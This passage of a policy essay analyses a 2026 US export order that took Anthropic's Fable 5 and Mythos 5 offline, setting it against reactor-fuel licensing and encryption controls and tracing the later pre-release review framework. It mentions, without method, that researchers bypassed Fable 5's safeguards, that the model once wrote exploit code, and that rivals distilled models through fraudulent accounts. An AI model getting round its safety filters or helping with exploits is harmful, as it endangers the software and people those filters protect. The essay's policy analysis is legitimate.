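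The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few approved partners |
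| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with more to follow |

Anthropic disputed the danger from the start, calling the flaws in Amazon's report minor and saying that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find them too. It later acknowledged that Fable 5 had in one case written code to demonstrate an exploit, but said that every other model it tested could do the same. Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

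Company staff and officials met almost daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong users. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

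He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stopped more innocent coding requests. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones had justified a worldwide ban. Reuters also saw conditions in the letter. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

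### Is an answer an export?

American export rules cover more than physical goods. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague from abroad, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. The Commerce Department can also tell a company, in a private "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one.

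The department fairly regularly uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but its restriction also covered Canadians and Danes.

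A deemed export also has to be a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 through an app or an API sends questions and receives answers, but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model.

The Commerce Department had taken much the same view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote use, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

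The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers may give away the technology a little at a time, through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the rules on deemed exports already exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. This comparison probably understates the problem, because American agencies say that Chinese companies distil models on an industrial scale. Still, distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it is a reason to limit bulk use by unknown customers but a poor reason to stop a Norwegian nurse from asking a single question.

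The essay discusses another theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. On that theory, a model that explained centrifuge design to a foreign user would be exporting centrifuge technology, much as a human engineer would. This fits the purpose of weapons controls better than a ban on the whole model does, but it doesn't match the June letter, which named two models and no particular kind of answer.

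No court settled any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which makes software for litigators and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It said its platform depended on Fable 5 and the order exceeded the department's powers under the 2018 law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The *Progressive* case of 1979 also ended without a higher court ruling on the disputed power, in that case the "born secret" doctrine, because the government gave up first. Officials in both cases kept a power they could try to use again.

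### How a reactor-fuel licence differs

An American company can sell reactor fuel abroad only if the US government has an agreement with the buyer's government, in which the buyer's government promises peaceful use and accepts inspections. The company then applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for an export license. The Commission publishes the application and considers the country, the plant and the amount before any fuel leaves.

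India's reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, show how this works when trust breaks down. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress passed a law requiring buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and India refused. In 1980 the Commission rejected two more shipments, but President Carter overruled it and the Senate allowed them by a margin of two votes. The United States later stopped supplying Tarapur and France took over, but the fuel already delivered stayed in India.

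| | Reactor fuel | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom officials check | A government and a few plants | At first every user's nationality, later a list of organisations |
| What the customer receives | The material itself | Answers, while the model stays with the host |
| When officials decide | Before delivery | Three days after release |
| What the supplier can take back | Fuel, if the buyer hands it over | Access, within hours, but no answers already given |

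A single letter was enough to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, with no need for inspectors or the consent of any foreign government.

Choosing among users was much harder. Officials who license reactor fuel look at a few dozen buyers, most of them electricity companies, whereas Anthropic described the withdrawn model as one "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Checking the passports of 200 million users at a rate of a million a day would take more than six months. A passport also shows only who opened the account. The Chinese companies accused of distilling Claude allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably borrow an American's account.

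Nuclear law sometimes sorts people by nationality. Americans may need permission from the Energy Department to share reactor know-how with foreigners, even those employed in the United States. The rule is workable because it covers a small profession whose employers know their staff. Project Glasswing is closer to this situation than the public version of Fable 5.

Anthropic never had to run the nationality check that the order demanded, because it shut out everyone. When officials let some users back on 26 June, they approved access by organisation and included foreign staff. A Canadian at an approved power company could then use Mythos 5, while an American outside the approved organisations could not. This resembles the licensing of reactor fuel, in which officials vet an institution and hold it responsible for its staff. The process took two weeks for a small group of organisations, most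 of which had security departments and existing contracts with Anthropic. Nobody has yet shown that a government can vet the general public this way.

### What happened to encryption

While Fable 5 was still switched off, Sherman argued that export controls work badly on software and data. The best-documented test of this claim is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

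Governments had a near-monopoly on strong encryption in the middle of the twentieth century. The United States classed it as a munition, and for years it generally let companies export only weak versions, with keys 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values. A computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in about 13 days, and a thousand such computers need 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home were out of reach of any computer.

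By the early 1990s the controls were increasingly failing to stop the spread of encryption, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the period. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then gave up. His supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally mail overseas, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

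The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption, but they also slowed it inside the United States, which officials had not intended. This was partly because companies disliked making one version for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into falling back on export-grade encryption from the 1990s. The rule was meant to keep foreign governments' messages readable, but it also made ordinary shoppers less safe.

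This history supports Sherman on published model weights, which people can copy as they copied Zimmermann's program. The controls on encryption are a weaker precedent for a hosted model such as Fable 5. Nobody abroad had a copy of it, so once Anthropic turned it off, people there had nothing to scan or pass on.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. In the thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans finds that controls on intangible transfers call into question the system's underlying assumption that technology is excludable, meaning that others can be kept from using it. Horowitz and Kahn make the same objection to treating AI like uranium. This objection is weaker for hosted models.

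As with encryption, people disagree about what an AI model is, and hosting the model does not remove this parallel. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), a historian's essay on the failure of the encryption rules, examines what such disagreement does to regulation. Officials saw encryption as a weapon, companies saw it as a product, and campaigners saw it as a form of speech. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated Fable 5 as a technology that crosses a border whenever a foreigner uses it. Many export lawyers saw it as a service, and Legion argued in its complaint that it was also information.

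### Rival models stayed on sale

Foreign companies sold strong encryption while American ones could not, and France replaced the United States as Tarapur's fuel supplier. Fable 5's users also had substitutes from the first evening, because the order covered no other company's models. If Anthropic's tests are right, several of those models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. A foreign spy who wanted that help could have used Kimi K2.7, which the department could not control.

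The order makes more sense if officials were worried about what else a bypass might give access to. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, so there was no equal substitute for that ability. A government that had just learned of one hole in the model's safeguards could not know within a few hours whether there was a larger one. Switching the model off until somebody had checked was a defensible precaution. Keeping Fable 5 off for 18 days is much harder to defend if the narrow fault was the only one anyone found.

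Lutnick presented the result as a success. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government did get a better filter, earlier access to future models and a promise of quick warnings about new ways to bypass model safeguards.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It warned that if withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make a model that is impossible to trick. The company did not deny that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted a law with a fair and transparent procedure. The order, sent in a secret letter on a Friday evening, did not follow such a procedure.

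Others suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. In February it had put the company on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security said that it was unclear why only Anthropic had received such a letter, and that the department could end the speculation by publicly explaining the threat. The department may instead have chosen Anthropic because its models led in hacking ability, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without published reasons.

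Defenders lost access immediately. Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world. The precaution against misuse had also taken the model from hospitals and power companies trying to fix their software, the organisations Project Glasswing was supposed to help.

### From recall to review

On 26 June, while the order was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it publicly as planned. It said the government had asked it to do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had received no export order and had broken no rule, but it had seen what happened to its competitor.

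*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in mid-July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could have the newest models first. Before then, Anthropic and OpenAI had largely chosen their own early users. A White House official responded that the administration does not approve releases by private companies, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post about having worked to "approve" Fable 5.

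The framework that the June executive order had called for was ready in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pieced together its main terms from people who had attended briefings:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either test.
- The government has 30 days to review a model before release. During that time the developer keeps it in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it, and logs their access.
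- Various officials take part in the review, not a single agency.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.

The exemption covers open-weight models, which are the hardest for a government to control after release. It also gives a developer that dislikes the review a reason to publish its weights, although few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a month's delay. Officials may have judged that they could do little about Chinese open-weight models, and may not have wanted to handicap American ones.

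A 30-day review also uses up some of the time it is meant to protect. Suppose a Chinese company working independently will match a new American model's hacking ability six months after the American company could have released it. If nobody outside the government can use the model during the review, defenders have five months with it instead of six. Defenders such as hospitals and software companies lose no time if they get the model on the first day of the review, so the delay depends on who counts as a trusted partner and when their access starts. Axios could not establish who the partners would be, or whether any allied government would qualify.

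Just Security's analysis of the June order points out that a developer and the government might agree never to release a model broadly, and to keep it among themselves and a few chosen partners. That might be the right decision for a model that could help start an epidemic, but the same arrangement would let a president reward friends. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this, but it might never become public if the list of partners is secret.

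Conner calls the whole arrangement "de facto licensing". He used the term again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, and noted that the framework was still unpublished. The president's opponents are not the only critics. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary programme compulsory preapproval, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would never learn the reasoning behind any decision. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds that the government can impose the review through its purchasing, because a developer that wants federal contracts has to accept their terms.

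"Licensing" fairly describes the effect, but a real licence would give developers more protection. An applicant for a nuclear export licence knows which rules apply, can read the decision and can challenge it. A developer under the August framework cannot be sure whether its model is covered. It can in theory refuse the review, but it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law could let the government act as quickly as it did with the June order, while still forcing officials to give reasons within days. It would also have to specify how a host should separate permitted users from forbidden ones. Otherwise, the next company to receive an order at short notice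 will probably shut out everyone, as Anthropic did.
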